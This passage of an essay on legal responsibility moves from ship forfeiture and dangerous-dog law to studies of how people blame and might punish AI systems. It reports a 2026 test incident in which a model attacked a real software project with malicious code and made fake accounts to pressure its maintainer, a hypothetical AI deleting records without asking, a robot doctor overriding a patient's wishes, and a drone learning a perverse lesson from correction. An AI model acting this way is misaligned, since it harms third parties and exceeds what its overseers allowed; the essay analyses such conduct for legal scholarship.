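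Justice Joseph Story wrote that the law treated the brig as "the offender", but he defended the rule on practical grounds. He called seizing a ship "the only adequate means of suppressing the offence or wrong", or of ensuring that the victim was compensated. Once a ship had left port, American courts often could not reach its crew or owners. Story also quoted Chief Justice John Marshall, who had conceded in an earlier case that "inanimate matter can commit no offence" and reasoned that a ship acts through its master.

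Story's practical argument does not fit his own case well. The owners of the *Malek Adhel* came to court to claim the ship, although they might have stayed away if the government had not been holding it. The forfeiture also did not compensate anyone, because the 1819 act divided the proceeds between the United States and the captors. In ordinary maritime cases such as collisions, however, the ship served as security for the victim's damages, much as a slave did in Rome.

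The Court's treatment of the cargo is also awkward, because it spared the cargo partly on the ground that the owners were innocent, after holding that the same owners' innocence could not save the brig. The act did not mention cargo, which settles the legal point. Story's best reason for treating the ship differently was that owners who put a master in charge of a ship accept the risk of what he does with it.

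### The deodand as an ancestor

In March 1971 the Pearson Yacht Leasing Company leased a pleasure yacht to two residents of Puerto Rico. The following year the authorities found marijuana on board and seized the yacht, which was worth $19,800. They notified only the lessees, who had registered the yacht. The company learned of the forfeiture when it tried to repossess the yacht over unpaid rent. Everyone agreed that the company had known nothing about the drugs.

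In *Calero-Toledo v. Pearson Yacht Leasing Co.* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the forfeiture and said that English laws for seizing smuggled goods had probably grown out of the deodand and the rule that a felon lost his property. But it also noted that American common law had never adopted the deodand. The Court had been just as cautious in 1921, when a seller lost a taxi that someone had used to hide untaxed spirits. It saw "some analogy" to the deodand, and added that the forfeiture rule was too firmly fixed to displace, whether the reason for it was "artificial or real".

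So the deodand is at most a distant ancestor of modern forfeiture. A rule's age is also a poor reason to take a yacht from a company that did nothing wrong, and in 1974 the Court gave better reasons. Forfeiture stops people from using the same yacht for drugs again, makes the crime less profitable and encourages leasing companies to be careful about their customers.

The first reason was weak here, since the company was already trying to take the yacht back. The third is stronger, because the risk of losing a yacht gives a company reason to vet the people who hire it, even though precautions are no defence. But the penalty has the same flaw as the deodand, because it depends on the price of the property. A firm that had rented out a $200 rowing boat would have lost $200 over the same marijuana.

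### Innocent owners and excessive fines

In its 1974 decision, the Court said it would be hard to justify a forfeiture if someone had taken the property without the owner's consent, or if the owner had done everything reasonable to prevent its misuse. The leasing company had not tried to show that it had taken every reasonable precaution.

*Bennis v. Michigan* (1996) weakened the hope that the Constitution would protect innocent owners. Tina Bennis's husband had used a car they owned together to meet a prostitute, and Michigan took the car, including her share. The Supreme Court held that her innocence did not make the forfeiture unconstitutional. States can still choose to protect innocent owners. Alabama, for example, let owners recover property if they could prove they had not known of its connection to a drug crime.

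The Constitution limits how much the government can take. At oral argument in *Austin v. United States* (1993), Richard Austin's lawyer told the Supreme Court that Austin had transferred two grams of cocaine to someone at his body shop in South Dakota. Austin pleaded guilty to a drug offence, and a state court sentenced him to seven years in prison. The federal government then sued his mobile home and body shop. The Supreme Court held that the Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines applies to these forfeitures, and it sent the case back so the lower courts could decide whether this one was excessive.

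That limit, which the deodand lacked, makes sense only if forfeiture is at least partly a punishment, even if lawyers describe the ship itself as guilty.

### Two borrowed cars

In February 2019, Alabama police stopped a student driving a car that belonged to his mother, Halima Culley. They found marijuana and a loaded handgun, arrested him and seized the car. The state began forfeiture proceedings ten days later, but Culley did not get the car back for 20 months. Lena Sutton, who had lent her car to a friend, waited 15 months to get her car back after police found methamphetamine in it.

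Both women could have recovered their cars in the meantime by posting a bond for twice the car's value. They sued, claiming a right to an early hearing on whether the police could keep the cars while the cases went on. In *Culley v. Marshall* (2024), six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Constitution requires a timely forfeiture hearing but no separate hearing before it. According to the majority opinion, the women had caused some of the delay themselves, since Culley took six months to answer the state's complaint and another year to argue that she was an innocent owner.

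Justice Neil Gorsuch was one of the six, but wondered in a separate opinion whether some modern forfeitures amount to "a revival of the archaic common-law deodand". Owners lose their property whether or not they are at fault, and they bear the burden of getting it back. The people who profit from forfeitures also have a reason to keep them going, as the lords who bought deodand rights did.

The parallel about profit is the most persuasive. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, pointed out that in 32 states and the federal system, the proceeds go to law enforcement budgets. Federal forfeitures brought in $2.5 billion in 2018. Keeping the proceeds can influence how officers investigate crimes. In a drug sting, they may pose as sellers instead of buyers, because they can keep a buyer's cash but have no use for a seller's drugs.

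Some agencies reportedly concentrate on cheap property because few owners will fight for it. If a car is worth $3,000 and a lawyer costs $4,000, even an owner who is certain to win loses less by giving up the car. In Detroit, owners alleged that the county would release a seized car for $900 the first time, $1,800 the second and $2,700 the third.

The comparison fails in one respect, because civil forfeiture requires a link to an offence, while a deodand followed a death and required no crime. When the police take a car, somebody has usually done wrong, even if it was not the owner. But the link can be loose. Gorsuch and Sotomayor both cite an estimate, from a campaigning organisation's brief, that up to 80 per cent of civil forfeitures involve no criminal conviction.

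Gorsuch's historical point may undermine present practice more than the deodand comparison does. Courts accepted actions against ships because the people responsible were often out of reach, but Alabama had arrested both drivers and could easily find both owners. Early American practice was also gentler than the old cases suggest. Arlyck's *The Founders’ Forfeiture* (2019) disputes the idea that the government traditionally had almost unlimited power to forfeit property. It finds that Treasury officials granted relief to the overwhelming majority of owners who asked for it.

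The law may change. Justice Clarence Thomas joined Gorsuch's opinion, and the two of them would form a majority of five with the three dissenters. *Supreme Court Issues Flawed Ruling in Asset Forfeiture Case*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, suggested on the day of the decision that the Court might restrict forfeiture in a later case.

### Dangerous dogs

The UK's *Dangerous Dogs Act 1991* originally required courts to order a dog's destruction when they convicted someone of an offence involving a banned fighting type, or because the dog had injured a person while dangerously out of control. A-LAW's *The Dangerous Dogs Act* (2023), a commentary from an animal-law charity, points out that a single injury was enough, even if the real cause was the owner's poor control.

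The *Dangerous Dogs (Amendment) Act 1997* softened the rule. A court may now spare the dog if it is satisfied that the dog "would not constitute a danger to public safety". The *Anti-social Behaviour, Crime and Policing Act 2014* requires the court to consider the dog's temperament and past behaviour, and whether the owner or person in charge is "a fit and proper person". Under the 1997 Act, the test applies even when nobody has been convicted.

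An owner's character is a reasonable basis for predicting how dangerous a dog will be, because a strong dog is less dangerous with someone who will muzzle it than with someone who lets it roam. It may still seem unfair that the dog's life can depend on its owner's character. The court can also deal with the owner directly, by banning a convicted offender from having custody of a dog.

Under the *Dangerous Dogs Act 1991, Section 4A*, a court can make a *contingent destruction order*, which spares the dog as long as its owner meets certain conditions, such as keeping it muzzled or on a lead. The owner of a banned type must obtain a certificate of exemption, and the Sentencing Council's *Contingent Destruction Order*, a standard form of words for judges, allows two months for this. The form also prompts judges to give reasons, which can include how much harm the dog did and whether there were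 earlier incidents or warnings.

According to the law firm Hodge Jones & Allen's *Dangerous Dogs*, the Court of Appeal held in *Flack* that judges should consider a suspended order first, and should not order destruction if conditions would make the dog safe. Before recalling an AI system, a regulator might likewise ask whether its developer could repair it.

The firm warns that the presumption still favours destruction, so the defence needs strong evidence to rebut it. A dog may therefore be destroyed when the evidence is unclear. That is easier to justify if the dog has mauled a child than if it has nipped someone's hand.

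American procedures vary, but Girgen explains that a judge who finds a dog vicious can often order the owner to confine it. If confinement would not protect the public, the judge can have the dog killed or removed from the area.

The best-known American case began in New Jersey in 1991, when officials seized Taro, a 110-pound Akita, for allegedly biting his owner's ten-year-old niece. The family said he had only swiped at her with a paw after she provoked him with a drumstick. The surgeon who treated her lip testified that the wound had to be a bite. Taro had also reportedly attacked three other dogs, killing one.

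A judge ordered the dog Taro's death, and the appeals kept him in the sheriff's kennels for three years. The case cost more than $100,000. In 1994 the new governor, Christine Todd Whitman, saved him by using her power to return forfeited property, much as medieval kings had returned carts and horses, because she could not pardon a dog. Taro had to leave New Jersey for a new owner, and both owners had to accept liability for anything he did later.

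These conditions were less severe than death, but exile only moved the danger elsewhere. After a newspaper reported that Taro was living in Pleasantville, New York, the village formally objected.

### One bite after provocation

Taro's history makes his case hard to use as a test, so suppose instead that a calm dog with a clean record is lying in a park. A stranger hits it with a stick, and it bites his hand once and lets go. Suppose also that a court convicts the owner because the dog was dangerously out of control.

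| Rule | What the court must decide | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Forfeiture, as applied to the *Malek Adhel* | Whether the dog did the harm | The owner loses the dog, even if blameless |
| The Dangerous Dogs Act as passed in 1991 | Whether the dog injured someone while dangerously out of control | The dog dies |
| The Act today, with a careful owner | Whether the dog is a danger, and whether conditions would be enough | The dog lives, perhaps with a muzzle in public |
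| The Act today, with an owner who lets it roam and ignores court orders | The same | The court may order the dog's destruction |

The provocation makes no difference under the first two rules, because the bite has already happened. The American limit on excessive fines would not help the owner much either, because losing a mongrel that might sell for $50 is hardly an excessive fine, even if the owner might pay thousands to keep it.

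Under the present Act, provocation is useful evidence of how a dog is likely to behave in future. A dog that bites only when someone hits it is little threat to most people, but a small child might hit it without knowing better, so a muzzle in public may be sensible.

The last two rows of the table involve the same dog and the same bite but different owners. If the owner is the source of the danger, the court can ban him from keeping dogs, and rehoming the dog with someone more careful would protect the public without killing it.

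## Whom people blame when a machine causes harm

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the safety driver, who sat behind the wheel in case the software made a mistake, had been looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly.

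Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no grounds to charge Uber. The driver was charged with negligent homicide, although *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) points out that the software had also failed to recognise Herzberg. In 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and received three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with Herzberg's family less than two weeks after the crash.

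After a death like this, people can call the machine the cause, call it blameworthy, want it punished, or want someone to pay for the harm. These responses can have different targets. The software helped cause Herzberg's death, but the criminal court punished the driver and the company paid the family. Near Phoenix, people threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres, apparently in retaliation, though the vans belonged to a different company.

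### The person nearest the machine

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a person, such as the safety driver, who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that protects the driver in a crash. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator", according to a summary by EPIC, an ethnographers' organisation. In a medical example from *Unsafe at any AUC*, a chatbot recommends a dangerous drug and the blame goes to the nurse whose job was to catch its mistakes.

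The idea only partly fits the Uber case. The driver could have braked, and watching the road was her job. But Uber had chosen to rely on one person to watch a machine that rarely needed intervention, a task people do badly. Only the driver faced a criminal charge. The Harrow inquest of 1840 ended similarly, with a murder verdict against the engine driver and no penalty for the directors.

Experimental results differ on how common this pattern is. Research reviewed in *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) found that people held the occupants of fully automated vehicles responsible for crashes even though the occupants had no direct control, partly on the grounds that the occupants should have foreseen the danger. But *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) cites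 two studies of automated vehicles in which people blamed the system more than the human.

### Cause and blame

Carro and Lagnado ran experiments in which British and American participants read short stories about hacked bank accounts. They rated the human and the AI system separately, from 0 to 100, on how far each had caused the losses and how much blame each deserved.

| What happened | Cause: AI | Cause: human | Blame: AI | Blame: human |
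|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user orders the AI to hack, and it does | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| A user asks the AI for money, and it decides to hack | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| The AI orders a person to hack, and the person does | 56 | 84 | 57 | 87 |
| The AI asks a person for money, and the person decides to hack | 27 | 93 | 26 | 94 |

People excused a machine for obeying orders, much as Celsus excused a slave, but they did not excuse a person who obeyed a machine. They blamed the AI more when it had chosen the crime itself, though still less than a person who made the same choice. In another version, the AI was seeking power and chose the goal as well as the method, but its blame stayed almost the same, averaging 73.

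The ratings also depended on who else was in the story. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped the security tests, participants rated the user as less of a cause but rated the AI about the same. When the story instead described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned and a tool that acted, the user's blame fell from 50 to 28, even though the user had done nothing differently. A defence lawyer could presumably reduce a user's blame in the same way, by describing the system in more detail.

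An older experiment had already found that people judge machines less harshly. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, told 513 Americans about Jarvis, who spreads a fertiliser that can pollute the groundwater. In different versions, Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot, and either knew about the danger or did not. Participants were about as willing to say that the robot knew as that the employee or the company did. They could have chosen a more cautious phrase, such as "had information", but were no more inclined to use it for the robot. Historians cannot test in this way whether the French clerks who accused pigs of murder meant it literally.

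Despite this, participants blamed the robot less than the employee or the company when people fell ill. They even blamed it less when the pollution made people ill than when rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody was harmed. Stuart and Kneer suspect that after harm occurs, people look for a human they can hold responsible. The result is fragile, because the difference was only just statistically significant when the robot knew of the danger and was not significant when it didn't know.

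In these stories the reader knows who did what. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies, with about 1,800 participants, in which nothing indicated who was at fault. The studies described a two-member team at a bank that made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants. Participants held a human more responsible, by 7 to 14 points out of 100, when the other member was an AI system than when it was another human. They did so even when they imagined themselves as the human.

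Nyilasy and colleagues found that people saw the AI as having less freedom to act, which helps to explain the shift. This also makes their result compatible with the hacking experiments. People blame a machine when they learn that it made the decision, but tend to blame the human when they don't know who decided. But the studies all used a bank's loan team, and the researchers did not register their plans in advance.

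### Wanting a machine punished

Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, argued that robots would open a retribution gap, in which people want to punish someone but have no fitting target. He also argued that this gap would be much harder to close than the liability gaps other scholars had discussed. Critics have replied that people can learn to control the urge to punish, or that the gap matters only if it destabilises legal institutions.

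Lima, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, tested whether people want to punish machines. They asked 3,315 Americans about an offence committed in medicine or war by an AI program, a robot or a person, and repeated the study with a representative sample of 244. On a scale from 0 to 3, participants in the main study rated how much punishment the machines deserved at 1.42 on average, compared with 2.41 for the people. They rated the machines' awareness of what they had done at only 0.54.

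The same participants doubted that punishing a machine would work. On a scale from −2 to 2, they averaged −0.89 on whether punishment would achieve retribution and −0.75 on whether it would deter the machine. They also opposed letting machines own assets (−0.96), which a machine would need to pay damages.

Participants thought that machines could learn from their mistakes (0.55), so Lima and colleagues suggest that people may really want the machine reformed. But participants who were more confident in reform did not want more punishment than the others, which counts against this suggestion. Some may have wanted punishment to warn developers, which the question about deterring the machine would not have measured. Many participants wanted no punishment.

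In a later set of studies with 1,153 participants, *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) found that people blamed designers and users more if the harm seemed worse or less fair. These judgments had little effect on how much they blamed the machine. That depended on whether they thought blaming a machine was a suitable response.

The experiments published in 2026 by Carro and Lagnado and by Nyilasy's team measured judgments of cause, blame or responsibility, but not whether people wanted the machine punished. Most of the evidence on punishment is therefore still several years old, from a time when few people had used an AI agent.

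### A mock jury with an AI system on the verdict form

A juror in a real trial cannot assign fault to an AI system. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, tested what happens to the blame jurors would have given it. They registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 199 Americans online, all with at least a bachelor's degree.

The participants learned a simplified legal test of fault. A party was at fault if it had failed to take reasonable care, the harm was foreseeable, and reasonable care would probably have prevented it. Each participant then judged two of four stories. In every story, the victim lost $100,000 and sued the user of an AI system and its deployer, which had also built the system.

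| Story | What the AI system did | Verdicts giving it some fault |
|---|---|---|
| Fake kidnapping | Made one of several fake recordings of an influencer's voice; a scammer used one of them to trick her husband | 16% |
| Weight-loss plan | Wrote a safe diet with a warning about kidney disease; the user added advice to fast, which damaged his friend's kidneys | 10% |
| Leaked manuscript | Repeated parts of an unpublished novel to strangers after an editor had uploaded it | 40% |
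| Data loss | Deleted a shop's records without asking while fixing a restaurant's website on the same server | 37% |

In the first phase, participants divided 100 per cent of the fault among the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI system. Of the 190 who passed the attention checks on both stories, 69 (36 per cent) gave the system some fault in at least one story. Any share above zero counted, including one participant's 2 per cent. The system received some fault in 97 of 389 verdicts (25 per cent).

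Some jurors treated the system as acting on its own. One gave it 65 per cent of the fault in the data-loss story for deleting records "without checking with anyone first", and did not blame the deployer separately. Another gave it 35 per cent but wrote that it could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed it to. Participants who thought everyday AI had more capacity for planning and self-control, or for pain and pleasure, were at most slightly more inclined to blame the system in the stories.

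### Where the machine's share went

In the second phase, Nguyen and colleagues told participants that the AI system was not a legal person and could not bear any fault, then asked them to divide the fault again among the other three parties. They call it *blame leakage* when the system's share goes to the victim or the user instead of the deployer.

Three participants happened to give identical first verdicts on the leaked manuscript, and then revised them differently:

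| Verdict | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors, first phase | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Juror A, second phase | 10% | 55% | 35% | Excluded |
| Juror B, second phase | 12% | 47% | 41% | Excluded |
| Juror C, second phase | 25% | 30% | 45% | Excluded |

Juror A moved the system's whole share of fault to the deployer. Juror C moved blame to the victim and the user, and even lowered the deployer's share. Juror B is harder to classify because the victim and the user each ended up with more fault, but B had only scaled up the three remaining shares to total 100 again.

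The estimates of leakage differ because they treat people like B differently. On the absolute measure, the deployer should absorb everything, so B's verdict leaked 8 points. Blame leaked in 71 of 97 verdicts (73 per cent) on this measure. It went to the user alone in 31, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17. On the proportional measure, scaling up is acceptable, so B's verdict leaked nothing. Blame leaked in 26 of 95 verdicts (27 per cent) on this measure, to the user alone in 13, to the victim alone in 10 and to both in three. The proportional count omits two verdicts that gave the system all the fault, because they left no other shares to scale up. Both measures ignore very small changes.

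The proportional figure better measures how many jurors changed their minds about the relative fault of the people and the company, but the absolute figure matters more for compensation, if one accepts that a deployer should answer for its system. If a court subtracted the victim's share of fault from the $100,000 loss, the victim could recover $90,000 under A's verdict, $88,000 under B's and $75,000 under C's.

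That condition may not hold for some of the verdicts. Nguyen and colleagues wrote the kidnapping and weight-loss stories so that the deployer had not contributed to the harm, and about a quarter of the verdicts that blamed the system came from those two stories. In the weight-loss story, a juror who shifted the system's share of the blame to the friend who recommended fasting may have been correcting a mistake, since the system's diet plan was safe. On the absolute measure, this shift still counts as leakage.

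The experiment also had no control group that divided the fault a second time without hearing that the system was not a legal person, so some of the changes may simply be second thoughts. No group started with a form that left the system out, as real jurors do. The experiment therefore cannot show that victims in real trials receive less because jurors secretly blame a machine. The participants also worked alone, with no lawyers or other jurors to persuade them.

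Participants' verdicts still followed a pattern. They had answered questions about whether each party caused the harm, should have prevented it and could have prevented it. In 84 per cent of second-phase comparisons between two parties who had unintentionally contributed to the harm, participants assigned at least as much fault to the one with more of the duty or ability to prevent it. Shuffling the shares of fault at random would have produced 58 per cent.

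### Would jurors bend the facts?

In the third phase, Nguyen and colleagues explained how fault would determine payments and showed the amounts on a live calculator. A randomly chosen third of the participants learned rules under which payments changed gradually with fault. Each of the others learned one rule with a sudden threshold. Under one such rule, a victim with 50 per cent of the fault got nothing, but a victim with 49 per cent got $51,000.

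Jurors had a reason to shift their findings across the threshold, as English inquest juries seem to have done when they blamed a rope instead of a ship. But only 10 of 258 verdicts crossed it, compared with 3 of 131 among people who had not learned of any threshold. None of the four threshold rules had a clear effect on its own. When Nguyen and colleagues pooled the results for all four, they estimated that the rules raised the share of verdicts on the side favourable to the victim by 3.9 percentage points (margin of error 0.3 to 7.6). Because they assigned the rules at random, this estimate is firmer evidence of cause and effect than the leakage figures.

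The jurors who crossed a threshold did not mention the money. One cut the victim's fault from 50 to 49 per cent and gave the same reasons as before. Another raised the deployer's fault from 10 to exactly 51 per cent, the figure at which it could also have to pay the user's share. This juror did so by assuming that the company had promised to keep the manuscript safe, though there was no such promise in the story.

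### Satisfaction and cost

None of these experiments measured whether blaming a machine makes anyone feel better. Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025), in *Till I can get my satisfaction*, warn of a *satisfaction gap*, in which the law's response to harm by AI leaves victims and the public dissatisfied. Punishing a developer might not help, because people cannot choose to feel satisfied when someone other than the apparent culprit is punished, and neither might deleting the program, if people don't regard deletion as a punishment.

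Ungless and colleagues list open questions under five themes:

- which penalties for AI people would accept, and whether they would count deletion as one
- whether people act as they say they would
- whether they want different treatment for robots and for software without a body
- whether blaming an AI system reduces the blame on its developer
- whether making a system seem human changes how people want to punish it, and whether punishing it makes it seem more human

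In a 2004 experiment that Ungless and colleagues describe, participants discovered that a computer program had cheated them of their share of some money. They gave up part of their own reward so that the computer would get less, though they later recognised that money meant nothing to it. This suggests that people may want to punish a machine in the moment even if they would call it pointless in a survey. It does not show that punishing the machine made them feel better, or that a victim of serious harm would react like someone who had lost a few dollars in a game.

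The newer experiments are more informative about how blame shifts. In the hacking stories, adding the developer reduced the blame placed on the user and left the AI's blame almost unchanged, so blaming a machine does not have to excuse its maker. That is a reason to bring the company to court along with the person who was using or monitoring its system. In the criminal case over Herzberg's death, the driver was the only defendant.

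Nguyen and colleagues propose letting a victim recover the full award from either the deployer or the user of a generative AI system if both were careless with it. That would help when blame moves to a user with no money, but not when it moves only to the victim, as it did in 23 of the 97 verdicts on the absolute measure. A judge might prevent some of that by telling jurors that a deployer is responsible for its system's mistakes as an employer is for an employee's. The participants in the experiment learned only that the system could bear no fault, and had to decide for themselves who should bear it instead.

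## Can an AI system be punished?

In July 2026, during a security test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project with malicious code and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026). A person who did the same could face prosecution.

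Surveys suggest that some people want to punish machines, but that doesn't show that a court could do it or should. The argument for doing it has four premises:

1. The system did a wrongful act.
2. It had the state of mind that the crime requires, or the law can attribute one to it, as it does for companies.
3. A sanction would deter, reform or express condemnation.
4. Nothing cheaper would do as well.

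The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy, perhaps the best-known defender of punishing AI, relies heavily on the comparison with companies. In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Abbott and Sarch (2019) quote his view that once an AI system meets every element of an offence, "there is no reason to prevent imposition of criminal liability upon it". They disagree because, although they think the law could punish AI systems without contradicting itself, they think other measures would achieve much the same with fewer drawbacks.

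Abbott and Sarch use the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's definition of punishment, in which a legal authority deliberately imposes something "normally considered unpleasant" on an offender for breaking a legal rule. Switching Mythos 5 off as a precaution would not be punishment under this definition.

### Whose act is it?

Most crimes that involve an AI system are crimes by the person using it. Abbott and Sarch point out that nobody charges a rock with battery, because the person who threw it can be charged. Criminal law also covers less direct cases. An adult who sends a five-year-old to deliver drugs is guilty of the delivery, and a court could likewise convict someone who programs an AI system to break the law. Under the American felony murder rule, a burglar who startles a homeowner into a fatal heart attack can be guilty of murder. A legislature could write a similar rule for hackers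 whose program is designed to steal money and unexpectedly shuts down a power grid.

Abbott and Sarch use the term *Hard AI Crime* for harm that would be criminal if a person caused it, but for which the law cannot reasonably convict anyone. They imagine two expert programmers whose separate contributions to a self-driving car's software interact in a way neither could have foreseen, making the car target people in striped shirts. In other cases, many people might each have made a tiny mistake, and the police would have to pry into every lapse of attention to find someone to charge.

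*Revenge against Robots* (Mulligan, 2018) gives the example of a gardening robot that learns from experience and starts breaking windows instead of pruning bushes. No other robot of the same model does this, and the robot's programmers cannot explain the behavior. Mulligan concludes that the robot itself is the proximate cause, meaning the cause close enough to the harm for the law to count it. On this view, blaming the robot is as rational as being upset with a dog that bites the mailman.

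But the programmers' inability to explain the robot does not excuse them. *If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?* (Gless, Silverman and Weigend, 2016) compares the operator of an unpredictable robot to a zoo manager who lets a tiger out and pleads that nobody can control tigers. A company that sells ten thousand robots that learn from experience can expect a few of them to learn something bad, even if it cannot say what. Gless and colleagues would still convict only operators who failed to take reasonable measures against the risk. That leaves a gap where the company took such measures, but a narrower one than Mulligan's example suggests.

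Real cases so far have involved people as well as machines. In 2015 a program called Random Darknet Shopper spent $100 in bitcoin a week at an online marketplace for an art exhibition in Switzerland. It bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport, and the police seized the program along with its purchases. They later returned everything except the Ecstasy. Someone had chosen to have the program buy from that marketplace, so a prosecutor would not have needed to charge the software. The test of Mythos 5 ran with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. A court would want to ask about those settings before deciding that only the model was to blame, though they do not prove that anyone was careless.

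It is also doubtful whether a program acts at all. German theorists usually require an autonomous will, and American law requires a voluntary act, which excludes, for example, reflexes and movements during sleep. Abbott and Sarch suggest that a statute could impose a duty on AI systems to avoid certain harms and then punish the failure to do so. That would satisfy the formal requirement, but it would not settle whether the system had done anything that deserves blame.

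### A guilty mind

For most crimes a court must also find a guilty mind, such as intent, knowledge or recklessness. American courts can attribute an employee's crime to a company if the employee acted within their authority and for the company's benefit. Hallevy sees "no substantive legal difference" between convicting a company this way and convicting an AI system. Gless and colleagues chose Germany as the hard case because it has never accepted that a company can be truly guilty of a crime.

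The comparison with companies fails in the cases where supporters of punishment most need it. A company consists of people, so a court can usually attribute one person's guilty mind to the company. A Hard AI Crime may involve no person with a guilty mind. If it does involve one, a prosecutor can charge that person, as Abbott and Sarch concede.

A legislature could instead create strict liability offences, which need no guilty mind. Abbott and Sarch think the usual objection, that such offences condemn innocent people, is much weaker for a program with no interests to protect. But a conviction is a poor way to express blame if the court can convict without finding fault.

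Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch's most ambitious proposal in "Punishing Artificial Intelligence" is to infer a system's state of mind from its behaviour. Following the philosopher Michael Bratman, they reason that anyone who intends a result will adjust their actions to make it more likely. Suppose a self-driving car is heading towards a pedestrian, who jumps aside. Turning to follow the pedestrian would be evidence of intent, but staying in its lane and braking too late would not. To decide whether the system knew a fact, a court would ask whether it affirms the fact when asked, plans around it, and changes the plan on learning that it is false. The system would be legally culpable if it could take people's interests into account but behaved as if they mattered less than they do.

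When asked separately, Mythos 5 often answered that attacking would be harmful. Yet when the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked no less often. This would be damning evidence that a human defendant knew the act was wrong and did it anyway. But a model's training may have produced good answers to questions about harm and, separately, a tendency to pursue a goal by any available means, without the answers influencing the conduct. A prosecutor would need to show that the model had represented the harm while it was attacking, and its answers on another occasion cannot prove that.

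Gless and colleagues set a higher standard, drawing on John Locke and Immanuel Kant, for whom a responsible person is conscious of their own past and their own freedom. In 1952 Germany's Federal Court of Justice gave a similar reason for blaming adults, that they can choose right over wrong. Gless and colleagues wrote that robots in 2016 had no conscience and could not grasp what it means to have rights and obligations, but allowed that this might change if a robot could recognise its own actions as undesirable.

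*Robot Criminals* (Hu, 2019) sets a lower standard, under which a robot could be criminally liable if it makes morally significant decisions, can communicate its reasons and acts without immediate human supervision. *Robot Criminal Liability Revisited* (Hu, 2018) gives the example of a robot doctor that refuses to resuscitate a dying man, against his wishes, because it calculates only a 0.1 per cent chance that he would live another week. Present-day models can explain such a decision fluently, so they come much closer to Hu's standard than to Kant's. But the explanation matters only if it describes how the system actually reached the decision, and its fluency is not evidence that it does.

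Philosophers have not settled what free will is or whether human beings have it, and Mulligan tries to avoid the problem. Mulligan argues that a robot is either as blameworthy as a human being or like a rock, which neither deserves nor fails to deserve anything, and that in both cases its moral status gives no one a reason to spare it. This is equally true of a rock, so it removes an objection to smashing the robot without giving any reason to call the smashing a punishment.

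### A penalty that nobody feels

A fine on a robot would fall on its owner. Gless and colleagues add that destroying a robot might look like an execution to a human observer, but would mean nothing to a robot that had no will to live. The robot also could not connect its punishment with what it had done.

Abbott and Sarch reply that Hart's definition requires only something *normally* considered unpleasant. The Norwegian mass murderer Anders Breivik wanted to go to prison, and prison was still a punishment for him. But Breivik lost his liberty whether he minded or not, and it is unclear what a program loses. Abbott and Sarch draw on the philosopher Philippa Foot, who thought that a plant can do well or badly, given how its kind lives, without feeling anything. A program also has functions, so perhaps deleting it sets back its interests in this thin sense. But that view implies that uninstalling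 a calculator harms it. Joel Feinberg, another philosopher, held that a being without beliefs or desires has no interests that count.

Abbott and Sarch leave this open and offer the fallback of convicting the system without punishing it. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* similarly separates blame from suffering, arguing that future military robots could be to blame for a war crime even if they could not feel pain, and that whether to punish them would then depend on why people punish each other.

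If an AI system turned out to have experiences, a penalty could hurt it. But it would then have a claim to fair treatment, so the law could no longer convict it under strict liability, which requires no proof of fault and is acceptable only for systems without experiences.

### Threats, retraining and lost revenue

A sanction might change a system's conduct because the system weighs the threat, because someone retrains it, or because its developer loses money, and each of these depends on different facts.

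The media scholar Peter Asaro argues that deterrence works only on those who can see that their choice resembles one for which someone else was punished. Lemley and Casey argue in *Remedies for Robots* (2019) that a legal penalty deters a robot only if someone has included it in the robot's calculations. Suppose a trading program could make $1,000 from an illegal trade, with a 10 per cent chance of getting caught and a fine of $20,000. The expected fine is $2,000, so a program that subtracts expected fines from profits will not make the trade, while one that leaves fines out will make it even if the fine is $20 million.

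Programs of the first kind would be unusually easy to deter. The economist Gary Becker showed that a small chance of a heavy penalty can deter as well as the certainty of a light one. This seems unfair to people, since a few offenders are punished severely and the rest go unpunished, but Lemley and Casey see no need to treat robots equally. They warn, however, that penalties larger than the harm would make a well-designed robot behave worse, because it would also avoid things worth doing.

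Developers usually shape the behaviour of today's language models through training, rather than building them to add up fines, and the models can also read. A model could describe how its own situation resembles one that ended in another model's deletion, so Asaro's condition now looks possible to meet. But the resemblance might not affect what the model did. In the replays of the Mythos 5 attack, information about the victim should have mattered but made no difference. The replays didn't test deterrence directly, because that information wasn't about a penalty, but they give little reason to expect that a threat would have worked.

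Retraining does not require the system to care about anything, but it can still teach the wrong lesson. Lemley and Casey give the example of a drone that engineers were training to fly to the centre of a circle. Whenever it strayed outside, they switched it off and someone carried it back in. The drone learned that when it was far from the centre, the best way to get there was to leave the circle, so the intended correction acted as a reward.

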